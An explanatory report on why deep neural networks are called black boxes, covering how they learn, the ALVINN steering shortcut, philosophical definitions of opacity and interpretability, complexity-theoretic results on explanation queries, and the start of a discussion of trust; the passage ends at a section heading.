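# Why deep learning is called a black box, and what trustworthy AI research asks of it

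## What does it mean to call a deep network a black box?

A deep neural network, or deep network, is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple units. It learns its numerical weights from data instead of having a programmer set them. Deep networks classify medical scans, score loan applicants, steer cars and produce the text of chatbots. People call them black boxes because their inputs and outputs are visible but the process connecting them is hard to understand. This opacity matters most where a wrong output can seriously harm someone, as in medicine, credit or criminal justice, and it is one of the main concerns behind research on trustworthy AI. Researchers in this field study what a system must have before people are justified in relying on it. They usually name four goals: accuracy (being right on data the model has not seen), robustness (staying reliable when the inputs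 change), interpretability (being understandable to people) and fairness (treating people and groups without unjustified differences).

### How a network computes and learns

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function called the activation function. A unit with inputs $x_1$ to $x_n$ therefore outputs

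$$\sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

where the $w$'s are the weights, $b$ is the bias and $\sigma$ is the activation function. One common choice of $\sigma$ leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. Units sit in layers. The input layer holds the raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, every later layer works on the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the answer. The layers in between are hidden layers, and a network with more than one of them counts as deep. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from input to output.

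An invented network with one hidden layer, for example, sets a credit limit from an applicant's savings and income. Hidden unit A computes savings + 0.5 × income − 1, and hidden unit B computes savings − income. Each unit outputs zero if its result is negative. The limit is 2 × A + 3 × B. For an applicant with savings of 1 and income of 2, A is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, B is 0 because 1 − 2 is negative, and the limit is 2. For an applicant with savings of 2 and income of 1, A is 1.5, B is 1, and the limit is 6. B accounts for half of this second limit but contributed nothing to the first.

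In a real network nobody picks these numbers by hand. Training starts from random weights, runs examples with known right answers through the network, and measures the error with a loss function, such as the square of the difference between the right answer and the output. Then it adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the rule for one step, which for a single weight comes to

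$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \epsilon \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\partial L/\partial w$ is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss rises as this weight increases and the others stay fixed. The learning rate $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. The slopes for all the weights together form the gradient, which gives gradient descent its name.

Suppose the right limit for the first applicant was 3. The network's output was 2, so the squared loss is 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step changes the nine numbers like this:

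| Number | Before | Slope of the loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: weight on savings | 1 | −4 | 1.04 |
| A: weight on income | 0.5 | −8 | 0.58 |
| A: bias | −1 | −4 | −0.96 |
| B: weight on savings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: weight on income | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B: bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output: weight on A | 2 | −2 | 2.02 |
| Output: weight on B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Output: bias | 0 | −2 | 0.02 |

A second forward pass for the same applicant now gives about 2.52, and the loss drops to about 0.23. Unit B's numbers do not change, because B was at zero for this applicant and small changes to them would have made no difference. Real training repeats such steps over many examples. Engineers then try the network on a test set of examples not used in training, and they usually put it to use if it does well. The procedure never requires anyone to know what a particular weight is for.

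The original credit network has only nine numbers, so anyone who studies it for a few minutes will notice that a higher income lowers the limit once savings exceed income. An applicant with savings of 2 and income of 1 gets a limit of 6, but the same applicant with income of 2 gets 4. People hope to catch this sort of fault by understanding a model.

Large networks have billions of weights. Some developers publish all of them, so anybody with enough computing power can repeat the forward pass and get the same output, but nobody can simply read the reasons for that output from the weights. Information in a network is spread over many connections. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, compares this to the way a brain stores a phone number, with no one place for the first digit. More access does not help much. Stein and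 Raidl point out that a researcher who has the learning algorithm, its settings, the training data and the source code has a complete representation of how the weights came about, but will still find it very hard to predict, even roughly, what a different way of choosing the starting weights would do.

### From radar sets to a driving network

The phrase "black box" spread from wartime radar research at MIT, where amplifiers, receivers and filters came in black-speckled enclosures and a user needed to know only what each one did to a signal. Cybernetics, the postwar study of control and communication in machines and living things, turned the idea into a method for studying systems, and W. Ross Ashby devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to it. Without opening the device, an experimenter flips its switches, records what happens, and gradually builds a model that predicts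 its behaviour. This can't reveal which internal structure the device has, because indefinitely many structures can produce the same behaviour. Norbert Wiener, another founder of the field, contrasted the black box with a "white box", a system built to a known structural plan.

Engineers draw up a neural network's structural plan, so by Wiener's test it is a white box, and it has no casing to stop people from looking inside. But the plan specifies only the layers and connections. Training sets the weights, which determine what the network does.

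By the early 1990s, critics regularly faulted neural networks for being black boxes, and the best-known story about the problem dates from then. Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a network to steer a vehicle from camera images. A person drove for a few minutes while training adjusted the network's weights to reproduce the driver's steering, and then the network took over. According to Scientific American, the vehicle swerved when it came to a bridge one day in 1991, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. The network had been using the grass along the roadside to tell where the road went, and the grass ended at the bridge.

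The network, called ALVINN, was tiny. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network* describes a network with a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels as input, five hidden units, and 30 output units that each represent a steering direction. The highway network in Pomerleau's thesis had four hidden units, and Waibel counts 3,994 weights for a network of that size in the lecture slides *ALVINN*. ALVINN had only one hidden layer, so it would not be called deep today.

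In his thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) identifies the fault more precisely. The stretch of highway he used for training had grass along its entire left side, which appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the camera image. The further left the vehicle drifted, the bigger the triangle grew and the more the vehicle needed to steer right, so the triangle's size predicted the correct steering very well. Training put large weights on the pixels in the upper corners and gave little weight to the middle and bottom of the image. Researchers now call such a pattern a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. When a guardrail replaced the grass, the average steering error more than doubled, enough to take the vehicle off the road. Pomerleau tried a standard remedy, adding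 random noise to the training images, but it made matters worse because the noise hid the lane markings and left the big patch of grass visible.

One of the thesis's central claims is that neural networks "are not just black boxes", though people usually tell this story to show how opaque networks are. The reliance on the corners of the image is visible in a plain diagram of the weights, laid out like the picture. Where such diagrams were too hard to read, Pomerleau used what he called sensitivity analysis. He gave the network images of roads at systematically varied positions and angles, recorded how strongly each hidden unit responded, and multiplied the response by the unit's weight to the correct steering output. In one network, two of the four hidden units seemed to do only harm because they pushed the correct output down almost everywhere, but their role turned out to be pushing the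 wrong outputs down further.

So researchers could look inside at least this network. It had four hidden units, and the position and angle of the road were obvious quantities to vary. Pomerleau expected useful quantities to be harder to find in speech or character recognition.

### Opaque to whom?

People who call an algorithm a black box may mean that nobody knows how it works, or they may be protesting that the public cannot scrutinise it. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) describes the metaphor as expressing both complaints at once. The two complaints need different remedies, and in much of the literature on opacity, researchers try to distinguish them.

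Most discussion of this question starts from a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, which names three sources of opacity. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, summarize them as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is an example of secrecy. It is proprietary, though its documentation suggests that it is not too complicated to follow. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity. Technical illiteracy is a limitation of the user, and the remedy is education or a good interpreter. The magazine Nautilus describes an IBM scientist who built a model for an insurance company and could not explain it to the client, who had no training in machine learning. Training might not have helped, though, because the model was a neural network, and its complexity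 would remain even with full disclosure and a trained user.

The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell's article for leaving opacity itself undefined. Philosophers most often quote the definition Paul Humphreys gave in 2009, when he was writing about computer simulations. He called a process opaque to person X at time t exactly when X does not know, at t, at least one of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly those that bear on whether to believe the result. The same model can therefore be opaque to a patient but not to an engineer, or opaque now but not in ten years. Humphreys also had a stronger notion, essential opacity, which Ratti (2026) sets out in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. A process is essentially opaque to X if X, given the kind of being X is, could never know all the relevant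 elements.

Whether a network is opaque depends on what counts as "relevant", which Stein and Raidl note is often left vague. If every multiplication in a forward pass is relevant, a network with billions of weights is essentially opaque to any human being, and no research will change that. If a correct higher-level summary is enough, such as "it steers by the grass", opacity is a matter of degree and better tools can reduce it.

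*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three levels of opacity. Opacity is shallow when the people affected do not know how a system reached its decision but the institution running it could find out. It is standard, or "black box", opacity when the experts do not know either. It is deep when the experts cannot possibly know; "deep" here does not refer to deep networks. Müller's argument for deep opacity concerns data and privacy. Nobody can say for certain what a dataset reveals about people, because a future method or a merger with another dataset may reveal more. Data that seemed safely anonymous at release has often turned out not to be. The argument is convincing for open-ended questions about data, but it does not apply to a trained network with a particular input, where the whole computation is finite and can be inspected. It therefore gives no reason to think that the opacity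 of networks is permanent.

Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes inference-opacity, where experts cannot explain why a trained network gives a particular output for a particular input, from training-opacity, where they cannot explain how the training data led to the weights. Even the order of the data complicates explanations of training, because two identical copies of a network that see the same data in a different order are influenced by different examples. From here on, "opacity" alone means inference-opacity to experts with full access to the model.

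### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Terms for the opposite of opacity are used even less consistently. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that they meant several different things. Some meant transparency, an understanding of how the model works, while others meant post hoc explanation, useful information extracted from a trained model that may not reveal how it works. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes the same distinction, between how a model works internally and how and why it behaved as it did in a given case.

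Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The credit network above easily meets this standard, but working through one steering decision by Pomerleau's highway network would take about eleven hours at ten seconds per multiplication. A model is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model, which is a weighted sum of its inputs, arrives at a unique solution, but Lipton knew of no such guarantee for modern deep learning.

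These do not always go together, so Lipton rejects the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model with thousands of heavily processed inputs is neither simulatable nor decomposable, while a network that works on raw pixels at least has inputs a person can recognise. Even a weight that looks simple can mislead, since the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

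Humans fail all of Lipton's tests of transparency. A doctor cannot explain how her own brain works, and the reasons she gives for a diagnosis are post hoc explanations, which people still find useful. A machine's post hoc explanations may sound right without describing how it acted. Lipton gives the example of a system in which one model acts and a separate model, trained on explanations from human players, puts the strategy into words.

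*A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) uses "interpretability" for a passive property of the model and "explainability" for post hoc methods, but many writers use the two terms interchangeably. In this report, interpretability means the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model computed. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is simple enough to serve as its own explanation, so that explanation is faithful by construction. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, so someone has to check it against the model.

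## What makes a deep network hard to understand?

A short decision tree is easy to follow and a deep network usually isn't, but the two differ in so many ways that it isn't obvious which difference explains this. Writers have pointed to the number of weights, the use of continuous numbers, nonlinear activation functions, hidden units that don't represent anything in particular, and the piecemeal way training sets the weights. The answer matters in practice. If continuous numbers were the problem, for example, engineers could solve it with existing methods for restricting every weight to two values.

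### Adding one property at a time

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard asks whether each of the five candidates is enough to produce inference-opacity, which concerns a network's outputs, or training-opacity, which concerns the origin of its weights. A doctor can explain a diagnosis in two corresponding ways, by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

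To test whether a property makes networks opaque, Søgaard starts from models that people already accept as transparent and adds one property at a time. If the model turns opaque, that property is sufficient for opacity. Removing properties from an opaque network can miss a cause, because if two properties each cause opacity, removing one leaves the network opaque, just as a book on a difficult topic may still be hard to read after its sentences are shortened.

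The transparent models are small decision trees and small Naive Bayes classifiers. A decision tree is a set of nested if-then rules. Søgaard's example tree outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for blue cylinders and red boxes. A Naive Bayes classifier counts how often each feature, such as a word in an email, occurs in each class of training examples, then combines the resulting probabilities as if the features were independent. Søgaard ran no experiment with human readers, so whether a modified model still counts as transparent is a matter of judgement.

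Suppose the Naive Bayes model grows to a million numbers. Many machine-learning researchers would still call it transparent, because each feature contributes separately and a person could go through them one by one to find those that matter. This works if only a few matter. In a model that tells positive film reviews from negative ones, a 50-word review might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a 100-word review might contain eight and four. "These eight words outweigh those four" is a crude explanation, but still an explanation. As the reviews get longer, the list of deciding words becomes too long to hold in short-term memory, as would the steps of a decision tree with thousands of nested questions. Size alone is therefore enough for inference-opacity but not for training-opacity, because each number in the big model is still a simple count that anyone can redo from the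 data.

Size also makes it hard to tell whether two networks have learned the same thing. In the credit network above, hidden units A and B could swap places and take their weights with them. The limit would then be 3 × B + 2 × A instead of 2 × A + 3 × B, which is the same number. A layer of 10 hidden units allows 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 such orders, and every one of them gives a different list of weights for exactly the same function. Comparing two lists position by position therefore says little. (This doesn't make any single network harder to read, since a reader needs to understand only one of the orders.)

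Continuous numbers don't explain why deep networks are hard to understand. Small Naive Bayes models use them too, as probabilities, and count as transparent. So does a small decision tree that sorts people by whether they exceed a certain height and age.

Nonlinearity means that equal changes in an input need not produce equal changes in the output. The red-and-blue decision tree is already nonlinear, and simple tax systems work by similar thresholds. To answer the worry that one threshold may be easy but a sequence of them isn't, Søgaard chains two:

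$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 3x + 4 & \text{if } x > 30 \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 4f(x) + 3 & \text{if } f(x) > 15 \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If $x$ is 10, neither threshold applies and the result is 10. If $x$ is 20, $f$ leaves it at 20 and $g$ turns it into 4 × 20 + 3 = 83. If $x$ is 40, $f$ gives 124 and $g$ gives 499. In general, the chain returns $x$ up to 15, $4x + 3$ between 15 and 30, and $4(3x + 4) + 3 = 12x + 19$ above 30. A chain with three or more thresholds would take longer to trace, but so would a decision tree of similar length, and Søgaard attributes the added difficulty to size.

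The complaint about hidden units is that nobody assigned them a meaning. An input may stand for income, but a hidden unit stands for some mixture of inputs that training happened to find useful. Science is full of such mixtures, though. Mass is volume times density, and momentum is that product times velocity. A small tree with a question about mass in it doesn't become opaque. A mixture of several hundred inputs may well be unintelligible, but then the trouble is again the number of inputs. (Some researchers also argue that networks pack several features into the same units, which would make the mixtures harder to name.)

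In incremental training, the weights change a little after each small batch of data, and the batches usually come in random order. This can't affect inference-opacity, because a random draw of starting weights could, by an extraordinary fluke, match the weights that another network reached through long training. The two networks would be equally hard to understand, although one was never trained. Incremental training can contribute to training-opacity, however. Even in a network with two weights, millions of examples may have changed each weight, the final values may depend on the order of the examples, and developers often keep no record of that order. The problem is the dependence on order. ID5R, an incremental method for building decision trees, avoids it by guaranteeing the same tree whatever order the examples come in.

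| Property added to a transparent model | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Large size | Yes | No |
| Continuous numbers | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Hidden units with no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Training that depends on data order | No | Yes |

If this is right, methods that only make a network linear or discrete will not make it understandable. Pruning doesn't go far enough either. Some methods can remove 19 out of 20 weights with only a small loss of performance, but a network of a million weights still has 50,000 left. Søgaard recommends looking for a much smaller model that imitates the large one, and writes the search as a minimisation problem:

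$$\min_{\theta^a} \; \sum_{i} \ell(y_i^a, y_i^o) + \lambda \, \lVert \theta^a \rVert_0$$

The first term adds up the differences between the outputs of the approximation, $y_i^a$, and those of the original, $y_i^o$. The second counts the nonzero weights in the approximation, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between imitating the original accurately and keeping the model small. The formula compares the two models only by their outputs, so a small model can score well and still compute its answers differently from the network it imitates.

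### Do the properties matter in combination?

One objection is that deep networks are large, continuous, nonlinear, incrementally trained and full of hidden mixtures all at once, and the combination might make them harder to understand than any one property would. Søgaard replies that not every deep network has all five properties, since some leave out nonlinear activation functions and others use two-valued weights. All relevant deep networks are large, incrementally trained and full of hidden mixtures, but so are some models that people usually regard as transparent, such as online random forests (collections of decision trees that vote, updated as data arrive). He also reports finding no small inference-opaque model in the literature, and offers the bold hypothesis that none exist.

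The random forests are a weak example. If size is enough for opacity, a large forest should be opaque whatever people usually say about it, so only small forests can support the reply, and these show nothing about what happens when size and the other properties meet. There is also a plain mathematical reason to think that size and nonlinearity work together. Without the thresholds, the credit network's limit would be

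2 × (savings + 0.5 × income − 1) + 3 × (savings − income) = 5 × savings − 2 × income − 2

and the hidden layer would disappear into a single weighted sum. This happens to any network without nonlinear activation functions, however many layers it has. With the thresholds in place, each hidden unit can be on or off, and each pattern of on and off has its own formula. Two units allow up to four patterns, ten allow up to 1,024, and thirty allow more than a billion. Søgaard's verdict can survive this, because it says only that size suffices, and a weighted sum of a million inputs is still more than anyone can take in. But the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a given network is. He accepts in a footnote that one architecture may need a million parameters for what another expresses in a thousand.

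A possible counterexample to the hypothesis about small models appeared in January 2026, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks meant as test cases for interpretability. One family of these networks reads a sequence of numbers and reports the position of the second-largest. For a network with 10 weights and two inputs, ARC's researchers could derive from the weights alone that it errs about once in 13,000 cases, which matches its actual error rate. They had more or less worked out a network with 32 weights and three inputs. Despite substantial effort, they had not managed to explain a network with 432 weights, 16 hidden units and ten inputs, which is right 95.3% of the time. They found that five of its hidden units track the largest number seen so far, leaving out particular positions, but most of the other 11 were too densely connected for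 the same kind of analysis.

ARC's standard for full understanding is demanding. An explanation must let someone calculate the network's accuracy from its structure, without relying on too many unexplained coincidences. An expert who can say what five of the units do might already meet a looser standard. Søgaard could also reply that this network isn't small, since nobody can keep 432 numbers in mind. But the hypothesis sets no size limit for a small model, and if "small" just means that a person can grasp the model, then the claim that no small model is opaque is true by definition.

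### Why full access to training does not explain the result

On training-opacity, Søgaard thinks the reasons behind the weights are accessible only with the training history. Summarising that history would be a huge job, since he counts at least $m \times n^2$ interactions for a network with $n$ weights trained on $m$ batches, or $10^{18}$ for a million of each. Stein and Raidl are more pessimistic and think that even full access leaves training obscure. They compare training to the complex systems of natural science, such as the atmosphere or a population of predators and prey, and call the problem learning opacity. It is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity because it includes questions such as why training is fast or slow and whether it converges.

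Stein and Raidl trace the difficulty to three features of training, beginning with sensitivity to the starting point. The standard illustration is a formula from population biology, $x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$, in which each generation's size determines the next. After ten generations, a population that starts at 0.51 reaches 0.530, but one that starts at 0.52 reaches 0.996. Networks can be similarly sensitive to the recipe for drawing their random starting weights. In experiments they cite, changing one parameter of the recipe determined whether a network learned anything, and for another type of network different recipes moved the test error by up to 12%. Part of the reason is that a unit can start in a flat region of its activation function, where small changes in its input barely affect its output. The slopes for its weights are then near zero, so the weights barely move, as happened to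 unit B in the credit network.

The comparison is loose because the population formula reacts to a tiny change in one number, whereas these experiments changed the distribution that all the weights were drawn from. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that their claim depends on what counts as a small change.

The next feature is feedback, which the small credit network illustrates. At the first training step, the slope for A's weight on savings was −4, the product of twice the error (−2), the output layer's weight on A (2) and the applicant's savings (1). That step reduced the error and raised the output weight to 2.02, so at the second step the slope is about −1.92 for the same applicant. Each weight's update depends on the current values of other weights and in turn affects their later updates. In a realistic network, this makes it very difficult to find a usable formula for how the weights develop.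 Researchers have to run experiments and generalise from them instead, with the usual hazards: experiments that favour the result their designers want, vaguely defined concepts, and statistical tests whose assumptions rarely hold. Stein and Raidl point out that some published findings about network behaviour have failed to replicate.

Training also depends on the data in ways that people can't foresee by looking at it. In an experiment by Koh and Liang, changing one training image too slightly for a person to see flipped the trained model's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. The order of the training examples also matters. Bengio and colleagues taught a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart by first showing it squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and its final performance depended on when they switched to the harder shapes.

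Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing these features would change how networks learn. Their evidence mostly concerns prediction, and if we can't predict how training will go, there is one good sense in which we don't understand it. Researchers can still answer questions afterwards by training again with one image altered, as Koh and Liang did, if they can pay for the computing. The difficulty of prediction also doesn't extend to inference-opacity, because the weights are fixed once training ends, so someone may understand what a finished network does without knowing why training produced that network rather than another.

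### Can the difficulty be proved?

Søgaard's test relies on judgements about what a person could follow. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, instead measure how hard it is for a computer to answer a given question about a model's output. They work out how fast the computation needed to answer it grows with the size of the model. If the question is easier to answer for one class of models than for another, they call the first class more interpretable with respect to that question.

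To keep things simple, every feature and every output is 0 or 1. Three questions, which they call queries, do most of the work:

- *Minimum change*: what is the smallest number of features that must flip to change the output?
- *Minimum sufficient reason*: what is the smallest set of the input's features that settles the output, whatever values the other features take?
- *Counting completions*: if some features are fixed and the rest are free, how many of the possible settings of the free features (the completions) give the output 1?

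Suppose a lender uses a small linear model that adds 6 points for a steady job, 3 for owning a home and 2 for savings, and subtracts 4 for a missed payment. The lender approves anyone with at least 4 points. An applicant who has a steady job and owns a home, but has no savings or missed payments, scores 9, so the lender approves the application.

To find a minimum sufficient reason, Barceló and colleagues give each feature an importance, which is how much more its present value contributes to the decision than the opposite value would. For this applicant the job has importance 6, the clean payment record 4, the home 3 and the lack of savings −2. They then add features in order of importance until the chosen ones guarantee the decision. The job alone doesn't, because an applicant with a job, a missed payment, no home and no savings would have only 2 points. The job and the clean record do,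 because even with no home and no savings the applicant would have 6 points. So "she has a steady job and has never missed a payment" is a minimum sufficient reason. The job and the home are another, since an applicant with both would still have 5 points after a missed payment.

The other queries are just as easy here. The minimum change is one feature, because losing the job brings the total down to 3. If only the job is fixed, the other three features have eight possible completions, and all lead to approval except the one with a missed payment, no home and no savings.

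The method works because increasing a feature in a weighted sum always moves the sum in the same direction. You can therefore find the worst case by setting each free feature separately to its less favourable value. In a network, the direction can change with the values of other features. In the credit network, higher income raised the limit while savings were low, but lowered it once savings exceeded income. So the worst value of one feature may depend on the values of all the rest.

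Suppose a network has 40 yes-or-no features, and someone claims that 10 of them are enough to determine its output. The other 30 have $2^{30}$ = 1,073,741,824 possible combinations of values, and any one of them might change the output. A computer that checks a million combinations per second would need about 18 minutes to check them all. With 60 remaining features, it would need more than 36,000 years. ALVINN's camera image had 960 pixels, and even if each could only be black or white, the number of possible images would have 289 digits.

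Checking every completion is the crudest method. To show that cleverer methods are unlikely to be fast either, Barceló and colleagues prove that a network can imitate any logical circuit. If $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1, a unit that computes $x + y - 1$, with negative results set to 0, is an AND gate because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. A unit that computes $1 - x$ is a NOT gate, and every circuit can be built from these two gates. One can therefore turn a logic puzzle into a network that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs solve the puzzle. The puzzle has no solution exactly when the network outputs 0 for every input. A fast method for checking sufficient reasons in any network would therefore give a fast way to tell whether any such puzzle has a solution, and most computer scientists believe no such way exists.

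The table gives their results for three kinds of model. A decision diagram here is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which no feature appears twice on the same path. Decision trees are a special case. A perceptron is a weighted sum with a threshold, like the lender's rule. A multilayer network has at least one hidden layer.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
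| Minimum change | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but no one knows a quick way to find one in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check. For a $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem, even checking a proposed solution is hard. #P-complete problems, which ask for an exact count, are probably harder still.

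No query is easier to answer for multilayer networks than for decision trees or perceptrons, and most are strictly harder. This supports the common opinion that trees and linear models are easier to interpret. But neither of these simpler classes is easier than the other overall, and finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees, a standard example of a transparent model. Perceptrons and multilayer networks tie on counting partly because the query requires an exact number. A computer can approximate the count quickly for perceptrons but not for multilayer networks.

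Barceló and colleagues also compare shallow networks with deep ones. Ordinary complexity classes can't separate the two, because the queries are already hard for networks with a few layers. Using a finer classification, they prove that 6-layer networks are strictly more interpretable than 36-layer ones for the minimum-change query. The proof relies on an assumption about the levels of that classification and limits the precision of the weights.

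### One prediction or all of them

All these queries concern one input at a time. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compare them with global versions. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the output for every possible input. For the smallest sufficient reason, the results look like this:

| Model | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
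| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | Fast |
| Perceptrons | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer networks | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | coNP-complete |

Surprisingly, a global reason can be easier to find than a reason for a single input. This is because a single input can have exponentially many sufficient reasons from which no feature can be dropped, but a model has only one such global reason. A computer can therefore find it by going through the features once, in any order, and dropping every one that isn't needed.

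The global answer may not be very useful, however. Each of the lender's four features determines the decision for at least one applicant. Savings, for instance, determine it for an applicant with a job, a missed payment and no home. So the only global sufficient reason is the full list of features, from which the applicant learns nothing.

Another complication is that many completions never occur in reality. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, describe a decision tree that tells pictures of the digit 0 from pictures of the digit 1. Some set of pixels may be enough to classify any picture of a 0 or a 1, but a strict sufficient reason has to hold even when the remaining pixels show part of a cat. An explanation limited to realistic pictures would be more useful, but computing one requires a second model that recognises such pictures, and this model may have to be a neural network.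 *Hard to Explain* proves that all three queries then become as hard for simpler models (decision diagrams and perceptrons) as they are for multilayer networks.

A sufficient reason can also be too strict because it allows no exceptions. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies reasons that only have to hold with a certain probability, say 90%. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, an algorithm can find a global reason of this kind in polynomial time for any model that is quick to run, including neural networks. The algorithm starts with all the features and repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers the probability least, until dropping any more would push the probability below the target. The result contains no unnecessary feature, though a different, shorter reason may exist.

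For a single input this procedure can fail, because adding a feature to a reason can make it worse. If we know only that the lender's applicant has a job, seven out of eight completions lead to approval. If we also know that she has no savings, only three out of four do. On average over all inputs, extra features never make a reason worse, which is why the global search works. For one input, the problem is still NP-hard for neural networks, and unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a reason within some fixed multiple of the shortest possible length. This limit affects anyone who wants to know why a model turned them down, because that question is about one input.

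### What worst-case results leave open

The hardness results assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly. Nobody has proved this. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, according to which one standard type of logic puzzle takes exponentially growing time to solve. The algorithm in the disproof counts the solutions of such puzzles exactly in less than exponential time, so an NP-complete problem need not be quite as hard as most experts had thought. The algorithm still isn't polynomial, so the tables don't change. It may not help much with networks either, because rewriting a network as a puzzle of this type adds a variable for every gate, and the saving has to be measured against that larger number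 of variables. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a machine-checkable proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that such a proof doesn't automatically settle whether P ≠ NP.

Even if P ≠ NP were proved, the results would cover only the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works for every network, including networks built to contain a logic puzzle. Networks trained on photographs or loan records may be easier, and the proofs don't show how often hard cases occur among them. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest looking for the properties that make particular models hard in practice. They also don't claim that their notion of interpretability is definitive, since most definitions refer to what people understand.

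On that point, complexity theory and Søgaard's test can give opposite answers. A computer can quickly find a minimum sufficient reason for a linear model with a million weights, which the table classes as easy, but that reason may contain 400,000 features, too many for any applicant or loan officer to take in. The credit network belongs to the hard class, yet anyone can understand it in a few minutes.

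## Why is opacity said to prevent trust in high-stakes uses?

Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus some extra factor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, but they disagree about what that factor is. People rely on a chair not to collapse and on the weather not to turn freezing within the hour (both examples are from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*), but it would be odd to say that they trust the chair or the weather. Annette Baier argues that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed. Someone whose alarm clock breaks is only disappointed, but a friend who promised to wake her and forgot has let her down.

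On this strict view, nobody can trust a deep network, although people can trust or distrust its developers. AI researchers mostly use the word more loosely. Jacovi and Miller (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that a person trusts a model if she believes it will keep to some "contract", such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race, and accepts the risk that it won't. Using a system doesn't prove trust in this sense. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019) point out in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* that people may use an AI service they don't fully trust because they see no alternative.

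People can also trust a system strongly for reasons unrelated to its quality. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic program because its screens look professional. Her trust is unwarranted, even if the program is excellent, because she would trust it just as much if someone secretly made its predictions worse.

One account distinguishes two kinds of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how a model reasons and finding that reasoning acceptable. Extrinsic trust comes from how the model behaves in tests or in use, much as a patient may trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Opacity rules out intrinsic trust, so trust in a black box has to come from its behaviour. Critics give four main reasons why this is not enough when the stakes are high: errors can stay hidden, people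 can't contest decisions, it is unclear who is responsible for mistakes, and professionals can't weigh the output against other evidence.

### Errors that accuracy tests miss

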